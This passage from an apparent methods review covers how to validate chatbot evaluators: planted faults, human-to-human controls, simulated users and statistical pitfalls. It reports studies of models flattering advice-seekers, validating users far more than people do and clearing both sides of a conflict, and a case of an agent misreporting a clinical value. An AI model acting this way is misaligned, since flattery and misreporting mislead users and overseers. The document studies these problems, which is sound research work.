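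Subtler faults make the test harder, but they also make the right verdict less certain. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about documents such as research papers and company reports. One conversation in each pair had a single fault in one turn, such as contradicting an earlier claim or forgetting an instruction. GPT-5.5 wrote the two separately, so a judge could not find the fault just by looking for the one passage that differed. To get credit, the judge had to identify the worse conversation, the faulty turn and the type of fault.

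Automatic checks removed 379 of the 1,200 pairs. The researchers then examined 120 of the remaining pairs themselves and found 17 with an ambiguous or wrong label, mostly among the pairs that judges found hardest. When a judge disagrees with the label on a very difficult pair, the label may therefore be at fault.

Which model wrote the conversations also affected the results. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 judges on the pairs it had written, but seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them. Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed.

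### Planted faults and natural ones

Unlike a correlation, known-fault tests can help explain why an evaluator agrees or disagrees with people. When two versions of a reply differ in only one respect, a consistent difference in their scores must come from that change. Judges' explanations can add detail. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts in which judges had called a run safe although the agent had misreported a clinical value. In nine, the judge had noticed that the value contradicted the patient's record but still passed the run. Clearer instructions about which errors count might help in those cases, but not when the judge overlooks the error.

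However, these tests cover only the faults that testers think of. Vasselli and colleagues acknowledge that their damaged replies reflect their assumptions about where evaluators are weak. Current chatbots seldom jumble their words, and an evaluator that catches every jumbled reply may still miss a subtly condescending one.

Planted faults can also be easier to detect than natural faults of a similar kind. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 language models check computer-chip designs. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 natural errors, which other language models had made while writing the code, but 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted error often changes a single visible symbol, while a natural one is in code that otherwise looks right. The models wrongly rejected correct designs about equally often in both tests.

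*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a larger gap in a system that answers questions by querying a database. The system's judge-based checks led it to withhold 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, but it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the language model produced itself. The figures for planted errors are inflated, because the system also withheld more than a third of the unchanged correct answers.

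Neither study involved chatbot conversations, where the gap could be larger or smaller. To measure it, a team can have people find natural faults in a random sample of conversations, then compare how often the evaluator catches those with how often it catches planted ones. The random sample also shows how common the faults are, which matched pairs cannot show because half of their conversations are faulty by design.

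## Designing a human-to-human control

A human-to-human control is a set of conversations between two people that the evaluator scores with the same instructions it uses for the chatbot's conversations. It provides a baseline for deciding whether the chatbot's rate of a problem is high. Suppose an LLM judge labels 12% of a chatbot's conversations repetitive. If it also labels 11% of the human conversations repetitive, the chatbot may repeat itself no more than people do, or the judge may mistake normal conversation for repetition. If it labels only 1% of the human conversations repetitive, the chatbot probably has a problem.

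### What human scores are good for

The control shows how often people display a trait, and it also provides a reference for interpreting scores. For example, an average of 6.8 out of 10 is hard to interpret without knowing that conversations between people average 7.0 and typically differ from that average by 1 point.

Züfle and colleagues also use human conversations to make scores from different judges comparable. They selected 32 of the CANDOR conversations between strangers, each with a success score based on the participants' own survey answers. A new judge scores the same 32 conversations, and a formula then gives its scores the same average and spread as the participants' scores:

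adjusted score = human average + (judge's score − judge's average) · human standard deviation / judge's standard deviation

The participants' scores average 0.785 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.094. If a judge's scores for these conversations average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, its score of 7 becomes 0.785 + 0.094, or about 0.88. This conversion puts judges on a common scale but doesn't make them more accurate, because it never changes a judge's ranking of conversations. It also adjusts all scores the same way, so it cannot remove a bias against people or chatbots.

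A control can also show that an evaluator misjudges human conversation. If it rates half of the ordinary chats as incoherent, even though the people in them clearly understood each other, the evaluator's instructions or the transcripts need fixing.

However, people won't necessarily get the top score. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers judge whether replies made sense and whether they were specific to the conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would fit many other conversations. People's replies made sense 97% of the time but averaged 86% across the two measures, which means about 75% were specific. Vague replies are a normal part of conversation, so a chatbot that never gave one could outscore people without being better to talk to.

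Human conversation is a natural upper limit only if the score measures how closely a speaker resembles a person, as in *Spot The Bot*. Even in that study, readers did not always recognise people. When at least one of two readers labelled a real person "human", both did so 84% of the time.

### Four ways to build the control

Researchers can have a person secretly take the chatbot's role, have a person and a chatbot continue the same conversation, have both write replies at fixed points, or compare unrelated collections of conversations. The table shows what, besides the speaker, can differ between the human and chatbot conversations in each design.

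| | Person in the chatbot's role | Same conversation continued | Replies at fixed points | Unrelated collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Same if assigned | Same at first, then may drift | Same | Usually different |
| Length | May differ | May differ | Only the reply's length may differ | Usually different |
| Role and setting | Same | Same, but the person joins midway | Same text, but no live partner | Usually different |
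| Motivation | Person is playing a part | Person has little stake in the outcome | Person has little stake in the outcome | Usually different |
| Knowledge of who is speaking | Researchers can hide it | Researchers can hide it | No partner who could know | Usually different |

Putting a person in the chatbot's role keeps the user's task and expectations the same. In *Beyond Words* (2025), participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI, and an online waiting room made it more believable that they would meet a person. But the person playing the chatbot types more slowly, knows less about many subjects, and may start to imitate a chatbot.

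A script makes human partners more consistent but less natural. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), the human partner followed a script, did not know the study's hypotheses, and could not see the participant's earlier chat with the chatbot. Every participant talked to the chatbot first and then discussed the same topic with the person. This fixed order would be a flaw in a control for an evaluator, because participants would have practised their arguments before they met the person. Randomising the order avoids this.

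Uncertainty about whether a partner is human can change the conversation. Participants in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) spent four of their eight rounds trying to find out whether their partner was human and the other four being questioned as the human, so their conversations are a poor sample of how people normally talk.

When a person and a chatbot continue the same conversation, the two versions start with the same topic and history but can soon diverge. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, replayed real sessions with a language model as the user, starting from the real user's opening message. In one session, the real user wanted a YouTube channel and chose alternate history for it. The simulated user chose internet mysteries, and its requests for a name, logo and banner all followed from that choice. A person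 who joins midway has a similar problem because they do not know the plans and memories of the person they replace.

The partner must also be the same kind of speaker in both versions. If a person talks to the human newcomer and a language model talks to the chatbot, both speakers differ between the versions.

Having people and chatbots reply to the same conversation openings removes these differences. Adiwardana and colleagues collected 1,477 openings of one to three turns, and had crowd workers and chatbots each write the next reply. In one opening, a speaker says they like science fiction films and is asked which is their favourite. A reply that denies liking films would contradict the opening. This design isolates the reply better than the others do, but it cannot reveal a fault that takes ten turns to develop, and its results depend on which openings the researchers chose.

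The same design works for the user's side of a conversation. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared 998 real user messages with a language model's reconstructions of them. An LLM judge rated how much the messages resembled a user's writing, giving the real ones an average of 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. The two sets differed most in how they paced information.

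Comparing unrelated collections of conversations takes the least effort, but the results are the hardest to interpret. The CANDOR conversations average 34 minutes, while Züfle and colleagues' flight-booking calls average just over 5. In CANDOR, always choosing the longer of two transcripts identifies the more successful conversation 61% of the time. In the calls, always choosing the shorter one matches the raters' view of which agent handled the task better 65% of the time. An evaluator that favours long conversations would therefore look fairly accurate on CANDOR and inaccurate on the calls, and would tend to give the CANDOR conversations higher scores whatever their quality.

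Human and chatbot conversations can also differ in how they are collected and rated, even when the instructions are nearly the same. For free conversation, Adiwardana and colleagues had crowd workers chat with their chatbot, Meena, and company volunteers chat with each other. The volunteers knew they were talking to a person, and the researchers note that people occasionally say odd things to a chatbot to test its limits. The crowd workers who chatted with Meena also judged its replies, while five outside readers judged each reply in the human conversations. Any gap between people and Meena could partly reflect these differences.

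### Blinding and matching

Blinding means hiding which conversations involve a chatbot. Researchers may need to hide this from the conversation partner, the human raters and the evaluator. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, had crowd workers rate some of the conversations from the Meena study. In each conversation between two people, one person counted as the system, and the researchers replaced every system's name with "System".

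Speaker labels can affect LLM judges too. Vasselli and colleagues found that adding a label such as "agent:" to a reply could change a judge's preference, so researchers should use the same labels in both groups. They can also score the same transcripts twice, once with a label suggesting a person and once with a label suggesting a chatbot. A consistent change in the scores must come from the label.

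Even with names removed, a typing error or a perfectly organised paragraph can reveal whether a speaker is a person or a chatbot. To check the blinding, researchers can ask raters to guess which speakers were chatbots after they have given their scores. If people and chatbots are equally common and the raters are right about half the time, the blinding worked. If they are right far more often, their opinion of chatbots may have influenced their scores. Editing the transcripts to remove stylistic clues is risky, because style may be part of what the evaluator should measure.

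Matching means making the two groups alike in everything except the speaker. Züfle and colleagues' flight-booking calls, for example, match people and AI systems on 40 tasks. Matching also makes the comparison more precise. If scores in both groups have a standard deviation of σ, and the two scores for the same task have a correlation of ρ, the average difference over n tasks has a variance of

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

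With a correlation of 0.5, a matched comparison needs half as many conversations as one with unrelated tasks. But 40 human conversations is still a small sample. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the margin of error for the difference between people and one AI system is about 0.3 points.

To match length, researchers can cut all conversations after the same number of exchanges. In *Spot The Bot*, people read only the first two, three or five exchanges (one, two or three for a collection of shorter conversations), and nobody read two versions of the same conversation. But if a chatbot has the fault of padding its replies, comparing only replies of equal length hides much of the padding. Researchers should report results with and without matching on length.

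### Unequal errors on people and chatbots

A well-matched control can still give a false result if the evaluator makes more errors on one group. Suppose 20% of conversations in both groups have a fault, and the evaluator detects 90% of the faults in both. Its specificity is 0.95 for chatbots but 0.80 for people, perhaps because it mistakes unfinished sentences and private jokes for faults. The table shows the results for 1,000 conversations in each group.

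| | Chatbots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty conversations flagged | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Sound conversations wrongly flagged | 40 of 800 | 160 of 800 |
| Share flagged | 22% | 34% |

The evaluator's scores show a gap of 12 points where there is none. With 200 conversations in each group, this false gap would be statistically significant in a standard test about three times in four. Adding more conversations would not correct the error and would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

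The evaluator flags a share (1 − specificity) + J · x, where J is Youden's J and x is the true share of faulty conversations. The reported gap between people and chatbots is therefore

gap = (chatbot specificity − human specificity) + J for people · x for people − J for chatbots · x for chatbots

In the example, this is 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.20 − 0.85 × 0.20, or 0.12.

If the evaluator's error rates are the same for both groups, the measured gap is only smaller than the true gap by the factor J, as it is between two chatbots. Unequal error rates can reverse the gap. If 10% of the human conversations had a fault, the evaluator would flag 27% of all the human conversations. People would then appear to have more faults than chatbots, although they had half as many.

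Both groups therefore need human ratings. Using the chatbots' error rates to correct the scores for human conversations would not help. Fiedler similarly found that one chatbot's error rates could not safely correct another's scores. In the example, this correction would leave the share of faulty human conversations at 34%, to the nearest point. If people rated a random sample from each group, researchers would find that the evaluator's rate is about 14 points too high for people and 2 points too high for chatbots. Subtracting these errors gives 20% for both.

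The samples cannot be very small. If each group had 125 rated conversations, about 100 of them usable, the 15-point difference in specificity would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* provides some direct evidence that a judge's errors depend on how human a text seems. People and an LLM judge scored messages from models that the researchers had steered, to varying degrees, towards writing like users. Without steering, the judge's average score for communication style was 0.60 points below the human average (1.63 against 2.23). At the strongest setting shown, it was 0.38 points below (3.39 against 3.77), so the judge exaggerated the improvement somewhat. The judge was harsher on the less human messages here, so researchers cannot assume that a judge's errors always count against human writers.

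### Agreement within each source

Adding human conversations to a validation set can also make an evaluator look better than it is. In Mehri and Eskenazi's study, raters' overall scores averaged 3.10 for 44 conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku, 4.11 for 40 with Meena, and 4.60 for 40 between people. Suppose ratings within each source have a standard deviation of 0.6. An evaluator that recognises only the source could give every conversation its source's average.

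The overall average is 3.91. The source averages vary around it with a variance of

[44 × (3.10 − 3.91)² + 40 × (4.11 − 3.91)² + 40 × (4.60 − 3.91)²] / 124 ≈ 0.40

The variance within each source is 0.6², or 0.36. The evaluator's Pearson correlation with the ratings is therefore

√[0.40 / (0.40 + 0.36)] ≈ 0.73

This evaluator cannot tell a good conversation from a bad one by the same speaker, yet its correlation with human ratings is 0.73, which many researchers would consider good. With the two chatbots alone, the correlation would be about 0.64, so including human speakers raises it without any change to the evaluator.

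Researchers should therefore calculate the correlation between evaluator scores and human ratings separately for human-to-human conversations and for each chatbot. These correlations are less precise because each uses fewer conversations. With 40 conversations, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.63. If the correlations are similar across sources, researchers can subtract each source's averages from its ratings and evaluator scores, then calculate one correlation across all conversations. With all 124 conversations, the interval narrows to about 0.24 to 0.54.

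To compare people with chatbots, researchers must also check the evaluator's average error separately for human-to-human and chatbot conversations. An evaluator could score every human-to-human conversation a point too low and still correlate well with human ratings within each group.

Including human-to-human conversation can also distort correlations between system averages. Adiwardana and colleagues plotted their measure of sensible and specific replies against direct judgements of how human the replies seemed. The squared correlation was 0.96, but one of the few points represents people, who had the highest scores on both measures. Recalculating the correlation for the chatbots alone would show how much of the agreement depends on that point.

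### Replacing the human speaker with a model

Conversations between people and chatbots are expensive to collect, so researchers often have a language model play the user. This complicates a comparison with conversations between two people, because models now replace both speakers instead of one. Scoring only the chatbot's side does not solve the problem, since its replies depend on what the simulated user writes.

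*Spot The Bot* had chatbots talk to each other instead of to human users. It ranked the chatbots and estimated how many exchanges each one lasted before readers recognised it as a bot. A "bot" label after five exchanges means the chatbot became recognisable within those five, and a "human" or "unsure" label means it lasted at least five.

Labelling took about 25 seconds or less, while talking to a chatbot took two to four minutes. The rankings were also repeatable. In one of three collections, 33 conversations per pair of chatbots were enough to give the same ranking in 95% of random subsamples, and the other two needed more than 40. But a repeatable ranking may differ from the one users would give. *Spot The Bot* ranked a simple baseline above a system that had been among the best in a competition where people chatted with the chatbots.

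In *Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems*, Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues checked an automatic evaluation of a chatbot against people's judgments. The chatbot asked for charity donations and planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue. In automatic self-play, it produced more positive sentiment and a greater intention to donate than a version that did not plan. People agreed that the planning chatbot was friendlier and more confident, but they were less willing to use it again.

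Svikhnushina and Pu used the same language model both to play emotional users and to score the conversations. With the best prompt, its average scores for the chatbots had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with ratings from people who had chatted with them. But there were only four chatbots, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.13 to almost 1.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons of simulated and real users as scarce, but several larger ones have appeared since. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. According to an automatic check of the final database, the agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users,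 and reached 77.8% with some.

The simulated users were easier to deal with than real ones. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulated users also tended to volunteer more details and complain less. As a rater, GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed and how willing people would be to use it again, but slightly underestimated its success on the task. Rewriting one simulator's prompt to address the differences made it more human in some respects but less human overall.

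Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found errors that an overall average would hide. They selected 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often an agent had succeeded with a simulated user. The agent's average success rate was 50% with the simulated user, by design, and 45.2% with people in the United States. But on tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, its success rate with people was only 39.0%. Weighted across the six levels, the two success rates differed by an average of 15.1 points.

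Part of the difference on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. They ran each task five times, and a task that failed every time may have done so partly by bad luck. But bad luck can hardly explain the fall from 60% to 39.0%.

The agent's success rate also depended on who was using it. It succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated user also predicted success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. A human control therefore has no single correct value, so researchers should choose participants who resemble the chatbot's users and describe who they are.

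Participants in both studies were acting out written instructions. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) instead took 1,000 real chatbot conversations and had seven simulated users attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. Six of the simulated users wrote between 309 and 2,102, and the seventh, a model trained on real users' messages, wrote 90. The simulated users were also easier to please. However, they all talked to GPT-4o-mini, while the real users had talked to various other chatbots, so the difference in chatbots may explain some of the extra praise.

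In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They collected 909 conversations in which people worked with nine language models on maths problems or documents. They then gave a simulated user a detailed profile of each person's knowledge, preferences and writing style. With the best profiles, the Spearman correlation between ratings from the simulated conversations and human ratings was 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for documents, up from 0.61 and 0.55 without profiles.

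These correlations are between 27 group averages, such as one model's average on emails, not single conversations. For documents, people rated all the models about equally except Phi-3 small and medium, which they rated lower. If those two account for the six lowest of the 27 averages, a simulation that only separated them from the other seven models would reach a correlation of about 0.72. The 0.70 correlation is therefore weak evidence that simulated users can rank models of similar quality.

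Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether existing checks of simulated users would detect misbehaviour. They planted ten faults, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Three earlier sets of checks, including Dou and colleagues', each detected five or six. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had designed it to fill the gaps they found in the others.

They then used six simulated users to rank nine agents and compared the rankings with real users' reactions, as labelled by a language model. The simulated user from *SimulatorArena* did best, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67, meaning it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. The simulated user with the highest overall score for realism and usefulness ordered about 26 pairs correctly. One transcript shows how such errors can arise. The simulated user asked for a channel logo and banner, and said "perfect"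 both to an agent that delivered the image files and to one that only supplied text prompts for the images.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and level of difficulty. When a chatbot is compared with human partners, the repeated tasks show how much of the difference in scores comes from the simulated user. For example, a chatbot might average 7.5 with simulated users and 7.1 with people on the same tasks, while human partners in its role average 7.3 with people. If only its score with simulated users were used, the chatbot would appear to outperform the human partners, even though it scores lower than they do with people.

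## What comparisons of human and chatbot conversation have found

Comparisons of human and chatbot conversation give different results depending on whether researchers score single replies, whole conversations or particular behaviours. In an early comparison, raters preferred the chatbot's single replies, but the same raters preferred the people's conversations as a whole.

### Good replies and good conversations

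The comparison comes from the FED (fine-grained evaluation of dialog) dataset, which contains Mehri and Eskenazi's ratings of conversations from the Meena study. Of the 124 conversations, 40 were between two people, 40 were between a person and Meena, and 44 were between a person and Mitsuku, an older chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize for human-like chatbots five times. Five crowd workers read each conversation without knowing its source. They rated three individual replies, then the whole conversation.

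| Quality | Mitsuku | Meena | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, interesting (1 to 3) | 2.30 | 2.58 | 2.35 |
| Single replies, relevant (1 to 3) | 2.80 | 2.88 | 2.74 |
| Single replies, overall (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 4.19 | 3.85 |
| Whole conversation, depth (1 to 3) | 1.80 | 2.28 | 2.78 |
| Whole conversation, likeable (1 to 3) | 2.10 | 2.61 | 2.97 |
| Whole conversation, overall (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.11 | 4.60 |

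One explanation is that a plain reply can be good for a conversation. If someone mentions a bad week at work, "Oh no, what happened?" is not very interesting, but it invites them to go on. Mehri and Eskenazi likewise suggest that a weaker reply sometimes leads to a better conversation. Meena's replies were more interesting than people's, but its conversations had less depth and variety, which a rater cannot judge from a single reply.

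The choice of replies may also have affected the results. Mehri and Eskenazi describe the rated replies as "hand-selected" in one place and "randomly sampled" in another. Hand-picked replies may not be typical of their source. Raters in this study found Mitsuku's replies slightly more relevant than people's, but in the original Meena study 28% of Mitsuku's replies did not make sense, compared with 3% of people's. This is only weak evidence that the rated replies were atypical, because the two studies used different raters and questions.

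The published agreement between raters, which was above 0.8 for overall quality, was also probably too high. Each question had five ratings, and Mehri and Eskenazi dropped the one furthest from the average if it was more than half a standard deviation away. The furthest of five ratings is always that far away unless all five are equal, so the rule removed a rating whenever the workers disagreed at all.

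### The human baseline in the Meena study

Adiwardana and colleagues got the opposite result for single replies. They averaged the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. People scored 86% on this measure, the full version of the chatbot Meena scored 79%, and another chatbot, Mitsuku, scored 56%. Without its filter and tuned method of choosing replies, Meena scored 72%.

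This comparison covers every reply in the conversations, not just three. But different kinds of raters judged Meena and the people, which may explain some of the 7-point gap. Mehri and Eskenazi avoided this problem by having outside readers rate everything.

Both studies depend on the same small group of 21 company volunteers, who produced the 100 human conversations. The human score depends on the task. Crowd workers who replied to fixed conversation openings averaged 82% instead of 86%.

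### Two early automatic measures

Mehri and Eskenazi used their ratings to test an automatic evaluator, the FED metric. It relies on DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit conversations, and needs neither human ratings for training nor a reference reply. The metric calculates how likely DialoGPT is to respond to the chatbot with certain prepared comments. To measure interest, for example, "Wow! Very interesting" counts in the chatbot's favour and "That's really boring" counts against it. The score is

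Σ log P(favourable comment) − Σ log P(unfavourable comment)

where P is the probability that DialoGPT assigns to a comment.

The best version's Spearman correlation with human ratings of overall quality was 0.21 for single replies and 0.44 for whole conversations. Across all versions, the highest correlation for any quality was 0.52, for depth of discussion. The correlation for consistency never exceeded 0.12, perhaps because Reddit users rarely comment on whether someone has contradicted themselves.

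The 0.44 figure combines all three sources, so it may largely reflect the differences between them. This makes it weak evidence that the metric can tell a good conversation with Meena from a bad one.

Adiwardana and colleagues found a much closer relationship between human judgements and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts what people say next. Across versions of Meena, perplexity had a squared correlation of 0.93 with the average of two shares, the replies judged sensible and the replies judged specific. But perplexity is calculated from a model's predictions, so it cannot score a human speaker. A study with a human-to-human control therefore needs another measure.

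### Faults that simulated speakers lack

Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors in Human Social Interaction*, tested whether language models imitating human conversation reproduce behaviours such as misunderstanding each other, wandering off topic and avoiding questions. Their method, CoCoEval, starts from 300 points in real meetings and debates. At each point, a model receives a summary of the conversation, details of the participants and the previous 30 turns, then writes the next 30 turns for all the speakers. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, counts instances of ten such behaviours in the model's version and in what the people actually said next.

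When GPT-4.1 wrote all 30 turns at once with ordinary instructions, the judge found almost none of the ten behaviours. When it wrote one turn at a time, the judge found about 3.0 instances per 30 turns, compared with 5.5 for people. The first two columns of figures in the table break these results down by behaviour.

The other columns compare the judge with five PhD students. The students marked the same behaviours in 1,080 turns from 36 conversations, some by people and some by GPT-4.1, without knowing which were which. Their counts are averages over the five, and the correlation shows how similarly the judge and the students ranked the conversations by number of instances.

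| Behaviour | People, per 30 turns | GPT-4.1, per 30 turns | Students' count in check | Judge's count in check | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 9.8 | 42 | 0.67 |
| Evading a question | 1.24 | 0.00 | 16.8 | 38 | 0.66 |
| Going off topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 11.6 | 15 | 0.48 |
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 18.4 | 23 | 0.61 |
| Interruption | 0.39 | 0.00 | 33.4 | 12 | 0.67 |
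| Redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 10.4 | 12 | 0.19 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.27 | 0.00 | 4.6 | 6 | 0.21 |
| Contradiction | 0.17 | 0.00 | 6.0 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Factual error | 0.14 | 0.00 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Persistent disagreement | 0.09 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 2 | 0.32 |

The judge's counts of contradictions were almost unrelated to the students', though the students also agreed little with each other (0.21). The judge marked unclear intent about four times as often as the students and found about a third as many interruptions.

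If the judge over- or undercounts each behaviour by the same factor in all the conversations as it did in the check, correcting for these errors would lower people's rate of unclear intent from 1.35 to about 0.3 times per 30 turns. Interruptions would rise from fifth place to first, at about 1.1. People would still have more faults in total, at about 4.3 compared with 2.8 for GPT-4.1. The evidence that people have more of these faults overall is therefore stronger than the evidence about which faults they have most.

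The judge also scored whole conversations from 1 to 10. People averaged 5.2 for consistency and 5.7 for collaboration, and GPT-4.1 averaged 8.2 and 8.6 when it wrote one turn at a time. In a check on 54 conversations, the judge's scores correlated with the students' at 0.55 for consistency and 0.59 for collaboration, compared with 0.52 and 0.44 among the students themselves. But this check also pooled human and simulated conversations, which can raise the correlations.

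Whole-conversation scores can also miss large differences. After further training on real meetings and debates, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.3 and 5.7, almost the same as people. But it repeated itself 3.76 times per 30 turns, about five times as often as people did, and gave redundant information more than six times as often. In one example, the speakers do little except agree with each other.

Kamoi and colleagues had o4-mini remove fillers and unnecessary repetition from the human speech in two of the six collections, which could have made people look less repetitive than they were. But this can't explain why GPT-4.1 repeated itself more than people did overall, because in those two collections it repeated itself less than they did. Most of the excess came from the debates.

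In CoCoEval, the model plays every speaker, so the results don't compare people with chatbots talking to users. Imitating a committee member is a different task from helping a customer. Kamoi and colleagues also ran a small test closer to ordinary chatbot use, in which GPT-4.1 replaced the user in 25 real chatbot conversations. The simulated users never contradicted themselves, compared with 0.52 times per 30-turn continuation for real users, but they repeated themselves about twice as often. The judge scored only the users' turns, so the results are evidence about simulated users rather than chatbots.

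### A gap that widened over 23 turns

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's replies start out as good as a person's but fall behind as the conversation goes on. It used a negotiation exercise from a company that makes communication training, in which the trainee plays a customer and the program plays a software supplier. The human replies were the supplier's lines from the company's script. The researchers trained a small Llama 3 model on 90 of the company's other scenarios and had it write its own reply at each of 23 turns.

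Thirty-eight people each judged 11 or 12 of the 23 turns, choosing the better reply and then rating both. Most of them preferred the human reply at 20 of the 23 turns. Ratings for overall quality were almost equal at the start, but by the end the human replies were about 0.66 points ahead on the five-point scale, according to the researchers' statistical model.

In Lu and colleagues' data, the gap between human and language model replies widened mainly because the human replies improved. Ratings of the human replies rose by 0.027 points per turn, or about 0.6 points over the conversation, while ratings of the model's replies fell by only about 0.002 points per turn. The share of people who preferred the model's reply showed no significant trend. Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a sharp decline in the model's replies.

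The design favoured the human replies, because the customer's lines followed the script whatever the model wrote. At turn 12, the scripted supplier offers a free consultant for two weeks, while the model's supplier refuses any discount. The customer then thanks the supplier for the suggestion, which makes sense only after the scripted reply. Only 5% of participants preferred the model's reply at this turn. Later, the customer mentions an Excel workaround that only the scripted supplier had offered. The model might have done better if its replies could have changed what the customer said next, although some of them were curt.

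A professional script is also a higher standard than ordinary human conversation, because its writers could plan the ending and revise every line. The model had only 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's best chatbots. Although 38 people gave ratings, the trend is based on only 23 pairs of replies from one scenario.

To test other scenarios, Lu and colleagues looked for an LLM judge whose ratings agreed with the participants'. The best was Gemini 2.0 Flash with six human-rated examples in its instructions. Its ratings of overall quality had a Pearson correlation of 0.66 with the participants' ratings. In three more scenarios, about motivational interviewing, selling and consulting, its ratings also increasingly favored the human replies over time, but the difference in trend was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067).

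### Advice from people and from chatbots

Comparison with people is especially useful for traits with no obvious correct amount, such as reassurance, which is kind in moderation but can be flattery in excess. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much chatbots flatter or avoid challenging people who ask for personal advice. They gave 3,027 questions to 11 language models and compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same questions. GPT-4o labelled each answer for three behaviours.

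| Behaviour | People | Language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the person's feelings or views | 22% | 72% | 50 points |
| Gives indirect advice | 21% | 84% | 63 points |
| Accepts the question's assumptions | 60% | 88% | 28 points |

The models accepted the assumptions in 88% of their answers, and people did so in 60% of theirs. The gap is much larger for the other two behaviours. Without the human baseline, accepting the assumptions would look like the models' worst fault.

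Three annotators checked the judge's labels on 450 answers, 150 for each behaviour. These matched the annotators' majority label at least 83% of the time for every behaviour, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.65. The annotators agreed well with each other, though only after a pilot round in which they discussed their disagreements.

Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the two larger gaps. If people and models validated equally often, the judge's errors would have to create the whole 50-point difference, for example by missing validation in 25% of the human answers and wrongly finding it in 25% of the models' answers. The judge would have to be wrong on at least 25% of answers on average, but the check found errors in at most 17%. The gap in indirect advice would require errors in more than 31%. The 28-point gap in accepting assumptions would require errors in only 14%, so it could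 come entirely from a judge that treated the two groups differently. These limits are rough, because the judge's error rate on all the answers may differ from its rate on the checked ones.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Social Sycophancy*, an earlier version of the study, that Reddit users advise strangers, so their answers may not represent advice in close relationships. A friend might validate someone's feelings far more than 22% of the time. Length may also matter, because a chatbot often writes several paragraphs, which leaves more room for reassurance than the one blunt sentence a stranger online might write.

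In a second comparison, Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the consensus was that the poster was at fault, and took the top-voted comment as the human answer. The models were on average 46 points more likely than people to show the three behaviours. Supportive human answers are bound to be rare in such a sample, so this gap doesn't show how people and chatbots differ on conflicts in general. One model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, validated about as often as people on these posts and accepted their assumptions less often.

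In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often advice endorsed the user's actions, and report that 11 models did so "49% more often than humans". A chart of the results on The Decoder, a news site, shows a human rate of 39%, with the models 38 to 55 percentage points higher. On those figures, even the least affirming model endorsed users' actions about twice as often as people did, so the 49% is probably a difference in percentage points. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

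### Telling both sides they are right

A model may also disagree with people because it has different moral standards rather than because it flatters users. To separate these explanations, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers were, by consensus, not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other person's point of view. A model that applies any consistent standard should not clear both parties. On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases.

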